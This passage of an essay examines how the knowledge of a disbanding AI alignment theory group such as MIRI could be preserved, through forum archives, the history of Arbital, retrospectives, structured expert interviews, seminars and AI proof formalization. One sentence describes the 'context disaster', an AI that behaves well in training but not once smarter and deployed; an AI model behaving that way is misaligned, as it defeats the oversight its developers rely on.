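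A theory group could still test whether newcomers have learned its judgment. Someone could write new proposals, such as definitions of trust or possible theorems about successors, and ask former members separately which they would pursue. Newcomers would judge the same proposals without seeing the answers. How often the former members agreed with one another would show how closely a newcomer could be expected to match them. If they agreed no more often than chance, there would be little evidence of a shared standard to recover.

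The set of proposals would have to be fairly large. With 12 yes-or-no judgments, someone tossing a coin would match a former member on at least nine in about 7 percent of attempts. With 40 judgments, they would match on at least 30 in only about 0.1 percent of attempts. The proposals would also have to be new, since newcomers could look up old verdicts, and good enough that rejecting them took some skill.

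A good score would show that someone new had learned the group's judgment, but not that the judgment was sound. That would take evidence from outside the group, such as a theorem that helps someone predict how a real AI system treats its successor. The test can be run without that evidence, but it requires at least two former members who still remember how they chose between proposals, and someone to write 40 plausible proposals in a field that has produced only a few a year.

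## Forum archives and wikis, including Arbital

Someone who takes up MIRI's questions without help from the former team will have to rely on what its members put online. That includes papers, but the reasons behind the papers are mostly in forum posts, comments and wiki pages.

### Where the record is

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, holds the largest share. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, recounts that LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI helped to start in November 2006. In 2015 MIRI opened a separate site for technical work, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where Jessica Taylor explained in 2017 why the agenda on advanced machine learning had stalled. The AI Alignment Forum replaced MIRI's forum in 2018 and took over its posts, so Taylor's explanation is still online.

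Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only members can post there directly. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. Some researchers have also kept blogs, including Paul Christiano, who set out much of his early thinking about alignment on his. A blog lasts only as long as its owner and the hosting company maintain it.

### What forums keep and what they miss

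A forum keeps objections to an idea next to the idea, along with the author's replies. Abram Demski's reasons for losing interest in the original approach to the successor problem are public only because a reader asked about them in a comment thread. To explain why FHI's early research was so scattered, Sandberg's report quotes a LessWrong comment from someone at the institute, who wrote that FHI lacked unrestricted money, had to chase academic grants and so did some work it considered less relevant. Without that comment, a reader of the early papers would have trouble telling which ones FHI cared about.

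Forums also keep unfinished ideas. Raemon (2017) started *Raemon's Shortform* as a thread for thoughts that weren't ready for a full post, or that a longer write-up might make worse. Many LessWrong users now have such a thread. Former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen started his, *TsviBT's Shortform*, in 2024, and used it to complain that the alignment field "never understood" reflective stability, the property of a mind that keeps its goals while it examines and changes itself. He thinks people take the idea to be about getting guarantees, or about decision theory and ideal agents. He argues instead that a highly capable mind must have some source of knowledge, that this source involves deep changes to the mind, and that a lot of deep change means strong goal-directed forces are acting on everything in it. This reason for studying the successor problem differs from the ones in MIRI's papers,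 and he gave it in an informal note about seven years after joining the institute.

Most of what a group says and draws never reaches a forum. Sandberg calls the whiteboards in FHI's seminar room its "shared brains", and remembers often not reaching his office because he got into conversations with colleagues on the way. His report includes photographs of some of the boards, one of which shows an equation for maximising the good minus the bad in humanity's whole future. Sandberg jokes that it needs "some further filling in of detail". Readers who have only the photograph can't ask for that detail, as colleagues at the board could have.

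Private documents are missing too, and one of the more important ones describes a website that was supposed to solve this whole problem.

### Arbital

Arbital was a wiki that Eliezer Yudkowsky designed to explain difficult subjects, above all AI alignment. Alexei Andreev, the programmer who founded the company behind it, told its history in *Arbital postmortem* (2018). Yudkowsky proposed the project to him in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to map knowledge, found "a huge graveyard" of projects, and declined. He changed his mind in January 2015 after failing to think of a better idea for a company, reasoning that at worst he would build a tool useful to Yudkowsky.

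Each Arbital page was meant to explain one concept, unlike a Wikipedia article, which collects facts about a topic. Authors would mark which concepts a page taught and which it required. The site would use these marks and what a reader already knew to build a personal sequence of pages. For example, a page on the successor problem might require Löb's theorem. A reader who knew the theorem could go straight to the page, while another reader would first get a page that taught it. Explanations were the first of five planned parts, to be followed by debate, notifications, ratings of pages and ratings of users.

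This design helps when newcomers get lost because experts have forgotten what they had to learn first. It helps less with problem framing, because a list of requirements covers what readers need to know to follow a page, but not why anyone thought the problem was worth writing about, unless an author adds that.

Arbital opened privately to MIRI at the end of 2015, but for many months hardly anyone there except Yudkowsky used it. Andreev later regretted not moving the Agent Foundations forum onto the site, which would have brought in existing users. He and Yudkowsky also worried that a site about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never be widely accepted. So in 2016, after Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar had joined, the company turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics.

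Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and Nate Soares wrote one on logarithms. Readers loved the Bayes guide, though Andreev couldn't tell whether they liked Arbital's format or just Yudkowsky's writing. At its peak the site had about a dozen regular users who wrote a few pages a week, and 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came from an older guide by Yudkowsky. The team spent months adjusting the system of requirements on about 30 pages, too few to test it properly.

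In August 2016 Arbital raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom trusted Yudkowsky. Around the same time, the three staff took over the design from him. They soon gave up on mathematics and turned to debate. Users would write posts containing claims, and readers would mark how much they agreed with each claim or how probable they thought it was. In a draft announcement from around the end of 2016, Arbital predicted that its site would eventually replace LessWrong. In early 2017 Andreev burned out and took a month off. He came back wanting to build a blogging site for mathematicians. His two colleagues disagreed and left, and he worked on it alone until he burned out again. By early 2018 he was closing the company and handing its software to MIRI.

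### Many readers and few writers

Andreev concluded that everyone wanted to read intuitive explanations of mathematics, but almost nobody who could write them would spend the time. Similarly, nearly everyone he talked to wanted better online debate, but almost none of them would do any work for it.

A mathematician whom Arbital had invited to write in 2016 explained in the comments why they hadn't done so. They found it almost too easy to write for Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, because someone had asked for the explanation, they could see what had confused that person, and people quickly thanked them. On Arbital, they would have had to choose a topic, imagine every possible reader, and depend on other people's pages to prepare those readers. They wrote that it would have felt different if someone had asked them to explain logarithms to Alice, then to Bob, then to Charlie.

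Wikipedia faces many of the same difficulties and still finds writers. An early editor of the Czech edition attributed this to Wikipedia's community, saying that dedicated volunteers write most of the encyclopedia and stay because they work with other committed people, see their edits improved, and gain responsibility and even power. Yudkowsky replied to critics that he had designed incentives for writers from the start, but that the company never built them. Arbital's failure is therefore better evidence against the company's plan to build the software first and find writers later than against his whole design. One commenter pointed out that the team could have asked people to write some pages before building anything.

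For a disbanding group, the mathematician's answer is the most useful part of this story. Former members may write very little if asked to put everything they know into an empty wiki. They are more likely to answer a newcomer who is stuck on a particular definition, as Demski and Rob Bensinger did in forum comments. Such answers put some of their knowledge in writing, though they will be harder to find later than wiki pages.

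### A design that nobody else could reconstruct

In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document on what Arbital was and why it was needed. It was still unpublished when Andreev wrote the postmortem. Readers asked why somebody couldn't publish it, or record Yudkowsky explaining the design, and let others finish the job. Andreev answered that the exact design was "locked inside Eliezer's head". The team had looked for someone who thought enough like Yudkowsky to stand in for him full time, but found nobody. Andreev guessed he would need about 200 pages to specify just what the team had built, which was perhaps 15 percent of what Yudkowsky had described.

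Oliver Habryka, who worked at Arbital for a time, thought that nobody had got a good enough picture of what Yudkowsky wanted, even from reading his documents and having several long conversations with him. People who had done both would still quickly propose things that Yudkowsky considered very bad ideas. They were failing an informal version of the judgment test that newcomers to a theory group could take, even though they had advantages that most successors will lack. Yudkowsky was available, wanted the project to succeed and had already written a long explanation.

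It is less clear that they were missing something valuable. Andreev remembered messy, complicated features that suddenly fell into place and then seemed obvious, but also features that took a long time to build and that nobody, including Yudkowsky, used. One commenter thought that someone who can't turn ideas into a clear specification shouldn't be running a software project. If Yudkowsky settled many of the details only when he saw a proposal he disliked, he had no complete design for anyone to extract. Interviewers of former theorists will face the same difficulty, because a researcher who rejects a new definition may be applying a long-held standard or working one out on the spot.

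### Decay and rescue

After 2017 Arbital slowly stopped working. People couldn't register or log in, and pages loaded slowly if they loaded at all. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, an announcement of 20 February 2025, describes how LessWrong's staff worked with MIRI to move the public pages there. Yudkowsky alone had written roughly a quarter of a million words of these pages, mostly about alignment. The staff planned to redirect old links to the new copies once Yudkowsky approved. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, had already hosted a copy of Arbital for years, though the copy lacked many of the original's features.

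LessWrong rebuilt some of Arbital's features for general use. Authors can write several versions of a page, called lenses and shown as tabs, so someone who dislikes a page can add a rival version without deleting the original. They can also write the summary that pops up over a link, and link to pages that don't exist yet to mark concepts that still need explaining. Readers can again attach probabilities to claims. But the guides and the marks for required knowledge, which set Arbital apart from other wikis, came across only in a read-only form. They still work to some extent on the old pages, but nobody can use them on new ones.

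Arbital's pages had no fixed order, so LessWrong's staff chose about twenty for a reading sequence, arranged them with the help of paid test readers, and added a second list of harder pages. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection. One page in the main sequence covers mild optimisation. A mildly optimising AI asked to paint one car pink would paint one car and stop, instead of covering the galaxy in pink cars. Mild optimisation was also one of the eight problems on the 2016 agenda that Taylor gave up on. A page on the second list explains why people usually can't predict exactly what something smarter than they are will do, and the successor problem starts from this difficulty.

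There is little evidence of how much people have used the pages since. LessWrong readers gave the announcement 288 points and the reading sequence 208, but such votes reflect gratitude for the rescue at least as much as reading. The clearest report of learning is about mathematics, from a commenter under the postmortem who had given up on understanding Bayes' rule, then learned it with their daughter from Yudkowsky's guide. A similar report from a researcher who learned to judge alignment ideas from Arbital would be more relevant here.

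### How archives fail

According to Sandberg, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lost the ability to update its website in 2022, two years before it closed. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced the site on 16 April 2024. FHI now has a memorial site at a new address, with a list of selected papers.

Sandberg's footnotes cite many of FHI's old pages only as copies saved by the Wayback Machine, a service of the nonprofit Internet Archive. Sandberg used those copies to trace how FHI described its mission from 2005 to 2020. They include an April 2006 newsletter in which Nick Bostrom explained how the institute chose its questions. A group's former members are likely to put its best papers on a memorial site but less likely to think of an old newsletter, even though a later researcher may learn more from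 it about how the group worked.

A text can also survive after the material needed to understand it is lost. Arbital's draft announcement is now on LessWrong with comments from colleagues. They suggested softening a passage, "especially the word dictate", and cutting a point about people who exploit bugs. Neither the word nor the point is in the surviving text, presumably because the author took the advice. In a comment that still makes sense, a colleague advises against describing the shift away from mathematics as a new vision, because presenting the mathematics "as not-a-failure is pretty important PR-wise". A historian with only the finished announcement would get a more flattering account of why the company changed direction.

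Changes in vocabulary can also make archived pages harder to find. Arbital has a page on the "context disaster", in which an AI behaves well during training but not once it is smarter and in use. LessWrong's staff added a note that people now call this misgeneralisation. Without the note, a newcomer searching for the current term might miss the page.

Somebody then has to sort the material. Andreev complained in 2018 that people very rarely summarised online debates for the public. The best recent exception he could think of was Taylor, who had mediated a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano and written it up. Sorting has since become harder. In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, reported that new submissions had more than tripled in a year and that many of them broke its rules on AI-written text. Its moderators reject many submissions every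 month. If they stopped, the old discussions would be surrounded by far more unchecked text.

### One host with uncertain funding

Lightcone also runs the Alignment Forum and wrote much of the code for the Effective Altruism Forum. Since Lightcone took in the posts from the Agent Foundations forum and the pages from Arbital, most of the informal record of agent foundations has depended on one organisation, run by Habryka, the former Arbital employee.

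In its December 2025 appeal for donations, Lightcone said it needed about $2 million for 2026. Habryka expected to shut the organisation down if it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more. In that case he would make sure that LessWrong's content "somehow ends up in a fine place", but he did not expect to keep running the site on a much smaller budget. By June 2026, the counter on Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* stood at $1,457,155. If that total included every gift, Lightcone had raised about $57,000, or 4 percent, more than the $1.4 million threshold.

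Lightcone has few large donors to turn to. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, no longer funds it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does, but half of what that fund recommends for Lightcone currently goes towards repaying an earlier advance. Lightcone also bought a conference venue in Berkeley with a loan from the investor Jaan Tallinn. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* describes the debt as about $16 million "or-a-hotel". The interest is $1 million a year. The venue roughly covers its costs, and Lightcone could sell it, so the debt need not force the forum to close.

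LessWrong costs more than $1 million a year, and Lightcone estimates that advertising would bring in about $40,000. A newer source of income looks more promising. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a service that helps donors choose grants and keeps 3 percent of the money for Lightcone. The service has completed one round of grants. An earlier system that Lightcone helped build distributed more than $100 million over five years. If the new service handled $20 million a year, Lightcone would receive $600,000 a year.

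These sums pay for programmers and moderators more than for storage. One critic, quoted in Lightcone's appeal, argues that supporting LessWrong costs much less than the organisation spends. That is surely true of the text alone, which volunteers could copy and host cheaply, as GreaterWrong did with Arbital. So if Lightcone closed, most of the old posts would probably survive, but newcomers would lose the place where they can ask a question under a post from 2017 and have some chance that its author will see it. That chance may be worth more than the archive when people could explain what they know but haven't done so.

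### Writing for insiders

Forums have also let alignment researchers write only for each other, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The article reports that researchers in neighbouring fields have watched newcomers to AI safety reinvent existing methods because the newcomers don't engage with the usual academic conferences. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has warned that some of LessWrong's more confident claims lead established academics to conclude that its users know very little. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from its members, and the moderators don't regard a job in alignment as enough.

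In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, they were too busy, and "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The last reason is the most worrying for a group that may disband, because gaps in what its members write do no harm until the colleagues leave, and by then there may be nobody to fill the gaps.

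People defend forums as fast and free to read. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". That delay is a good reason to post experiments on the latest models straight away, but a weaker reason to do the same in agent foundations, where researchers have worked on the successor problem since 2013 and could have waited three months for peer review.

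The better argument for forum archives is that they open the field to newcomers. Lightcone says that in 2017 a newcomer needed at least 200 hours to understand the field from public material, if they could manage it at all, because so much depended on talking to a few researchers around MIRI and Christiano. By 2020, it says, people could do it in 20 to 30 hours by reading the best posts on LessWrong. Lightcone is judging its own work, and some of the improvement came from people who would have written good explanations anywhere. But Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who didn't work for Lightcone, also thought in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". That rating seems fair, since the forum made a large difference but newcomers still had to learn most things in some other way.

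Conferences were mostly closed to conceptual papers, so the alternative to a forum post was often a private document. Researchers can write both papers and forum posts, as Demski has done on the topic of trust, but a former member with no salary will usually choose just the forum post because it is quicker to write.

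## Retrospectives, interviews and teaching

Researchers know more than they write in forum posts, and while they are still available, they can share more of it through retrospectives, interviews or teaching. A retrospective takes only its author's time. An interview also needs someone who knows what to ask, and teaching can take both teacher and student months or years.

### What FHI's members recorded

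Sandberg wrote FHI's final report with input from former colleagues. He calls it an epitaph and a kind of oral history, and warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased.

It is most useful for explaining why FHI changed subjects. In its first few years the institute worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. Although academics and the public were still interested, it wound down most of this work from about 2010 because its members had come to think that AI and global catastrophes would matter more in the coming years. AI then became the main subject partly by accident. In 2009 Nick Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Someone with only FHI's publication list would notice the change but might attribute it to funding.

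The report contains much less about research that failed. In one sentence, Sandberg lists ways of making advanced AI safe that FHI's researchers explored, such as isolating it, making it indifferent to certain facts, getting it to accept correction and having it learn people's values. He cites papers on these methods but doesn't say which ones the researchers came to doubt. The failures he discusses are organisational. FHI put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and didn't adapt its informal structure well as it grew to about 40 staff. These lessons are more useful to someone founding an institute than to someone choosing a research problem.

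He also describes how FHI worked, for the benefit of would-be founders. It held very few planning meetings, tolerated eccentrics and cared little about credentials. It hired people for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to perhaps 30 percent of them. Part of what looked like a shared way of thinking may therefore have come from FHI keeping the people who already thought that way, and a course can't reproduce that selection.

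One member whom Sandberg quotes thought FHI had depended on "the right (rare) people" and their intellectual culture, not on any management process. An administrator who copied only the structure would be "like the cargo cult", a reference to Pacific islanders who reportedly built imitation airstrips to bring back wartime supply planes. The same member thought others could partly replicate FHI, because it had shown that such an institute was possible and its culture had spread to other groups. Members of a closed institute may overrate how special they were, but most of the practices on Sandberg's list only work if somebody can recognise a good idea or a good hire, and he doesn't try to explain how FHI's leaders did that.

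### A programme that missed its own target

In 2022 Adam Shimi, who wrote the forum essay on conceptual and applied research as adamShimi, ran an incubator called Refine at the AI company Conjecture. It aimed to produce a rare kind of person, a conceptual researcher with a radically different agenda of their own. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that two of the five participants were pursuing ideas that weren't radically different from existing ones, and one was still developing an agenda. Another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment. Shimi scored the program zero out of five against its aim.

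Shimi gave specific reasons. He had advertised on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that many alignment researchers come from, so the applicants were much alike and he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant was weak in at least one trait that independent theorists need, such as coping with insecurity or generating ideas. He spent most of the programme discussing two of his own ideas and giving feedback, when he should have started with a tour of the field and a concerted effort to find holes in existing models of alignment. A successor can check each reason separately, as with Taylor's post on the abandoned 2016 agenda.

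A researcher who had discussed the programme with Shimi thought his standard was too harsh, because even a perfect programme would rarely produce a new direction and most successes are variations on existing ones. That may well be right, and readers can debate it only because Shimi published both his goal and his assessment of the results.

Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hardest questions to the next generation and he had a plan for working on those questions himself. Former members of a theory group could give the same reason for doing research instead of teaching, but it is a good reason only if they expect to have enough time and money to finish the research.

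Retrospectives like these can preserve what Collins calls relational knowledge, but their authors have nobody to point out what they have forgotten to explain.

### Rewriting research for newcomers

Another writer can sometimes notice those gaps. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, use "distillation" to mean making research easy for newcomers to understand. They argue that a field that neglects this work builds up a debt, and every newcomer then has to spend extra time learning the field. They add that some researchers have a much more developed version of an idea than the public one, often because journals wouldn't publish the fuller version. When a group closes, its members take those versions with them.

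In a group of N people who all want to understand one another, suppose each spends a hours explaining their own work and b hours understanding each colleague's. Everyone then spends

a + b(N − 1)

hours in total. Extra effort on an explanation raises a once but lowers b for every reader. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so an extra hour of his time paid off if it saved each of them about 0.04 seconds. With eight readers, roughly the number of staff counted in agent foundations, each would have to save seven and a half minutes. Even an extra month's work, about 160 hours, would pay off if it saved each of the eight 20 hours, which seems quite possible for a subject that takes years to learn.

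A small readership doesn't by itself make distillation wasteful, but the author does the work and other people benefit. Olah and Carter think many researchers would enjoy distilling, but that it offers no career path and isn't treated as a real contribution. They also doubt that it can be left to less skilled writers, because a good explanation often changes the idea and may take as much understanding as the discovery did. Distill, the online journal that published their essay and was supposed to help, stopped publishing in 2021.

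In *Call For Distillers* (2022), the alignment theorist John Wentworth asked for people to distill research. He had once spent about two months turning some rough mathematics into a decent post, and he still hadn't written a good explanation of why the result was interesting. He suggested that some distillers work independently from published research and that others join a particular researcher or team. Only the second arrangement helps much with unpublished reasons, because those distillers can ask the researchers.

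The call led to a distillation contest for students, announced within three weeks, and a six-week course that began in September (*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*). But one reader who looked back on this wave of projects found many of the results mediocre and had come to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. The writers were often beginners trying to learn, so most weren't yet skilled at distillation. Another researcher suspected that they had personally learned more from months of explanatory writing than any reader would.

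A newcomer who rewrites a disbanded group's old paper while one of the original authors corrects the drafts will learn a good deal, even if hardly anyone reads the result.

### Advice on how to think

Some researchers have tried to write down their research judgment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on the hard problems of alignment for about ten years, mostly at MIRI. In 2025, he gave himself one day to write what he would tell a newcomer, and posted the result under the username tsvibt as *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*.

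His most definite recommendation is an exercise called Builder/Breaker, in which a researcher proposes a way to make a safe AI and then tries to find the fundamental reason it can't work. He advises newcomers to break about five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two of their own and break those too. He thinks people should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He also advises starting with complete designs, because someone who studies only one component may not notice that every component depends on another to solve the hard part.

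After each failure, he advises drawing a conclusion much broader than the evidence supports, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then trying to refute it. For example, someone who gives up on understanding minds through neurons because the approach is too indirect should ask whether every indirect approach has the same fault. If so, the objection would also apply to trying to understand AI systems by examining their internals. An experienced researcher might do this without noticing, so it is the sort of habit that gets left out of papers.

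Benson-Tilsen doubts that writing can do much more. He recommends Yudkowsky's less mathematical work, including the Arbital pages, but not much else, because he thinks researchers never stated the field's problems well. He writes, "You cannot read the understanding that you need." Wentworth is similarly pessimistic in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*. Its most important principle is to work on the field's central problems, but he expects that most people who don't already believe this will have to learn it "the hard way", as he did.

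Ryle argued that applying a rule well is itself a skill. But Benson-Tilsen's advice is partly a set of exercises, and written exercises can start someone practising a skill that no description would give them. The exercises don't come with anyone to mark them, though, and a beginner who has "broken" five proposals may have misunderstood three of them and need somebody more experienced to point this out. His notes for mentors suggest giving keen students firm but very general advice, as a climbing coach might tell someone to try more varied moves without telling them where to put their feet. Students then work out more for themselves, and may end up with a different judgment from their mentor's, which is good if the aim is to solve alignment but not if it is to preserve what MIRI's team knew.

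### Conversations on the record

A reader of that advice suggested a public dialogue between Benson-Tilsen and someone who thinks more highly of agent foundations, such as Demski. Benson-Tilsen had compared most work in that field to ancient Greek mathematicians amusing themselves while others wanted to reach the Moon. Their mathematics would eventually lead to calculus, but it would take a very long time. He was willing to have the dialogue but expected it to be frustrating, because his position was "basically just a guess about methodology".

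MIRI had tried something similar on a larger scale. From November 2021 it published long written conversations, mostly held on the chat service Discord, between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him, including Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. In one of them, Yudkowsky told Ngo that people would need to do homework exercises to grasp the concept of utility as he did, and that he didn't know how to prescribe those exercises. He then suggested one, which was to take someone whose choices seem to violate expected utility theory and work out how to extract money from them. For example, a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little each time to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C, and will then have C again but less money.

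Ngo could have found that example in a textbook, but not Yudkowsky's view that people needed to work through many such cases before the theory would change how they saw other minds. An opponent is good at drawing out this kind of remark because he doesn't accept what colleagues take for granted. But people defending a position have less reason to discuss the ideas they gave up on, and the conversations left much of the disagreement unresolved.

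Daniel Filan, who trained as an AI researcher, has hosted the podcast AXRP since late 2020. He interviews alignment researchers at length, usually about a particular paper, and publishes full transcripts. He asks why they wrote the paper and how it might reduce the danger from AI. His guests have included Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy. Such interviews take little effort and record why researchers framed a problem as they did. Abandoned approaches mostly come up in passing, because they rarely lead to a paper.

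### Asking about one hard decision

Psychologists have developed a more systematic way to interview experts. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco devised the *Critical Decision Method* in 1988 during a project with fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. The interviewer asks experts about one real, unusual incident instead of how they generally decide, which they often find very hard to explain. By 1989, Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor reported that researchers had used the method with paramedics and tank platoon leaders, and with design engineers and computer programmers, whose work is closer to a theorist's.

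Brown, Power and Gore (2024) describe the interview in *Cognitive Task Analysis* as four passes through the same incident. The expert must have personally made a decision that affected the outcome. In a study of intensive care, for instance, senior doctors each chose a difficult case in which specialists had disagreed about admitting a patient. The expert first tells the story from start to finish with as little interruption as possible. The interviewer then tells it back, the expert corrects mistakes, and together they draw a timeline and mark the turning points.

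In the third pass, the interviewer goes through the turning points in detail, asking what the expert noticed, what it meant to them, what they expected to happen and which other options they considered. The last pass consists of "what if" questions. The doctors had to say what a novice would have done, what they themselves would do differently with hindsight, and what they would advise someone facing a similar case.

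Training based on such interviews seems to work well. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies of cognitive task analysis, the family of methods that includes these interviews. On average, people trained with material from cognitive task analysis scored 0.871 standard deviations higher than people trained with material from other sources. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee did better than about 81 percent of the comparison group. The results varied a lot with the interview method and the type of training, and 20 studies is not many.

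Applying that figure to conceptual alignment research would be a mistake. Brown and colleagues report the greatest successes in medicine, aviation and the military, where instructors can usually see whether a trainee has performed a task correctly. They also say that interviewers should find out how an expert reached a decision without judging whether it was right. That is reasonable if the expert has put out hundreds of fires, but a theorist's judgment may not have been tested in this way, so an interviewer could accurately record bad judgment.

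The interviewer should also be nearly an expert, because asking good follow-up questions requires knowing the terms and the work well. In such a small field, few people outside the old team qualify.

### An interview for a departing theorist

A theory group could adapt this method before it closes. The interviewer would read the group's papers and spend a few days trying to prove something related. The theorist would choose one decision, such as giving up a definition of trust after months of work, and find any dated notes or emails about it. The interview might take two hours:

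1. "Tell me how you came to give it up, from beginning to end. What were you working on just before, and what did you do next?"
2. The interviewer retells the story and the theorist corrects it. They draw a timeline and mark each point at which the work could have gone another way.
3. At each of those points: "What first made you uneasy? What did you expect to happen if you carried on? What else did you consider? Who disagreed, and what did they want to do?"
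4. "What would a good newcomer have done here? What result would make you try again? Here are three new versions of the definition. Which would you work on, and which would you drop at once?"

Five people who each discussed three decisions would produce 30 hours of recordings, and each person would spend six hours being interviewed. Researchers have managed to analyse much more than this, as one study of emergency commanders collected more than 51 hours of recordings from 31 people.

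At least two members should describe the same decision separately. If their reasons differ, the group may never have had a single reason, or one of them may have made their account neater since then. The dated notes can help show which. The interviewer can also use the three new definitions from the last step to test newcomers later.

This procedure should work well for recovering reasons that nobody wrote down, and it might capture some of the signs a theorist uses to recognise a hopeless idea. It would miss approaches that people drifted away from without deciding to stop, because there is no decision to reconstruct. Separate interviews also cannot capture how the members argued. A recording of two former colleagues disagreeing about one of the new definitions would show this better.

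### Learning in the same room

Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* suggests why teaching may matter even more than preserving old ideas. It argues that adding people does little to speed up work that depends on having the right concepts, because in the worst case progress has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory. If so, a group that disbands before it has students loses the people who would have finished its work.

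Conferences provide the shortest contact. Iliad's *Announcing* invited applications for the third conference in a series on agent foundations, a five-day meeting for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. The topics included decision theory and logical induction, so the subject still attracts more people than full-time staff counts suggest. In five days, participants can find out who knows what and ask about a confusing paper, and they can keep asking afterwards, but they can't watch an expert develop an idea over several months.

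AFFINE, where Demski now works, held its first seminar in 2026, bringing thirty participants to a Czech chateau for a month. The mentors included Demski, Kosoy, Ngo, Jan Kulveit and Linda Linsefors, whose work as a MIRI intern contributed to one of the theorems about trusting successors. The organisers wanted participants to look for better ways to frame the alignment problem, partly because they expect AI to take over work on well-specified problems sooner than work on framing.

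MATS matches each newcomer with a mentor, but AFFINE's organisers thought there were too few good mentors to do this. They built an app in which participants could list topics they were willing to explain, and most of the teaching took place between participants. The organisers found it surprisingly hard to stop people from trying to produce something. According to one participant, they called a compulsory meeting halfway through to say that everyone was focusing far too much on visible output. They eventually succeeded by telling people that nobody expected significant progress within a month. The participants filled one whiteboard after another, and the organisers concluded that next time they should schedule less and leave more time for work at the whiteboards.

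A month later, participants rated their likelihood of recommending the seminar at an average of 9.1 out of 10, its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6, and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there.

The organisers warned against taking these numbers too seriously. People who give up a month for a seminar on alignment theory are likely to enjoy it, and there was no comparison with similar people who didn't attend. Refine's participants also all said they would highly recommend the programme, although none of them met its target. In a review of research on workplace training, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003) separately analysed what participants thought of a course, what they learned, how they behaved afterwards and what their organisation gained. The average effects were all about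 0.6, but the figure for opinions is based on 936 people and the one for learning on more than 15,000, so their similarity doesn't show that people learn more from courses they like.

AFFINE could measure learning by asking participants to judge new research proposals when they arrive and when they leave, then checking whether their verdicts moved closer to Demski's. Participants whose verdicts didn't move closer might still have learned something valuable, since the organisers wanted them to think for themselves.

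Peer teaching is good for spreading knowledge that at least one person present already has, such as why the field cares about logical induction. It can't supply experience that none of the participants has. The physicists Collins studied learned to build lasers only from people who had built one. Thirty newcomers teaching each other may well develop a shared standard for good answers, but it won't be MIRI's unless former MIRI members are there often enough to correct them.

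That takes longer than a month. FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018, gave young researchers two years at the institute, because most job applicants had been too narrow and too little interested in connecting their work with other people's. While the institute existed, the scholars could pick up its culture by joining in the discussions. AFFINE plans a fellowship for longer work, and Demski still mentors newcomers. But MIRI's old team no longer shares an office where a newcomer could spend two years listening to its members argue.

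## What AI systems can reconstruct from the written record

Newcomers who can't spend two years listening to MIRI's former team can still give an AI system everything the team published and ask it to fill the gaps. The results are easiest to judge in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

### Rebuilding a proof from its paper

In machine formalization, an AI system translates a written proof into code that a proof checker can verify. Many recent projects use a checker called Lean, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from a definition, an assumption or an earlier theorem. Even to show that x + 3 is less than 5 whenever x is less than 2, someone has to cite the theorem that allows adding 3 to both sides. Mathematicians leave most of these steps out of their papers because they expect readers to supply them.

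In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which packing of equal spheres is densest in eight-dimensional space. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had already shown that a suitable function would settle the question. Their theorem concerns a well-behaved function f whose value at the origin is positive and equals that of its Fourier transform f̂. If f(x) ≤ 0 wherever |x| ≥ r, and f̂ is never negative, then no packing can fill a larger fraction of space than the volume of a ball of radius r/2. Viazovska found such a function with r = √2, which limits the fraction to π<sup>4</sup>/384, or about 25 percent. A known arrangement reaches exactly that limit. She and several colleagues then solved the 24-dimensional case within a week.

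Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a master's student, began formalizing the eight-dimensional proof with colleagues. They wrote a detailed plan and divided the work into small tasks for volunteers. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026), an AI system called Gauss then helped to finish that case in five days and the 24-dimensional case in two weeks. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc., the start-up that built Gauss, says of the 24-dimensional case in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else". The resulting code is about 120,000 lines long according to Scientific American, and more than 200,000 according to EPFL.

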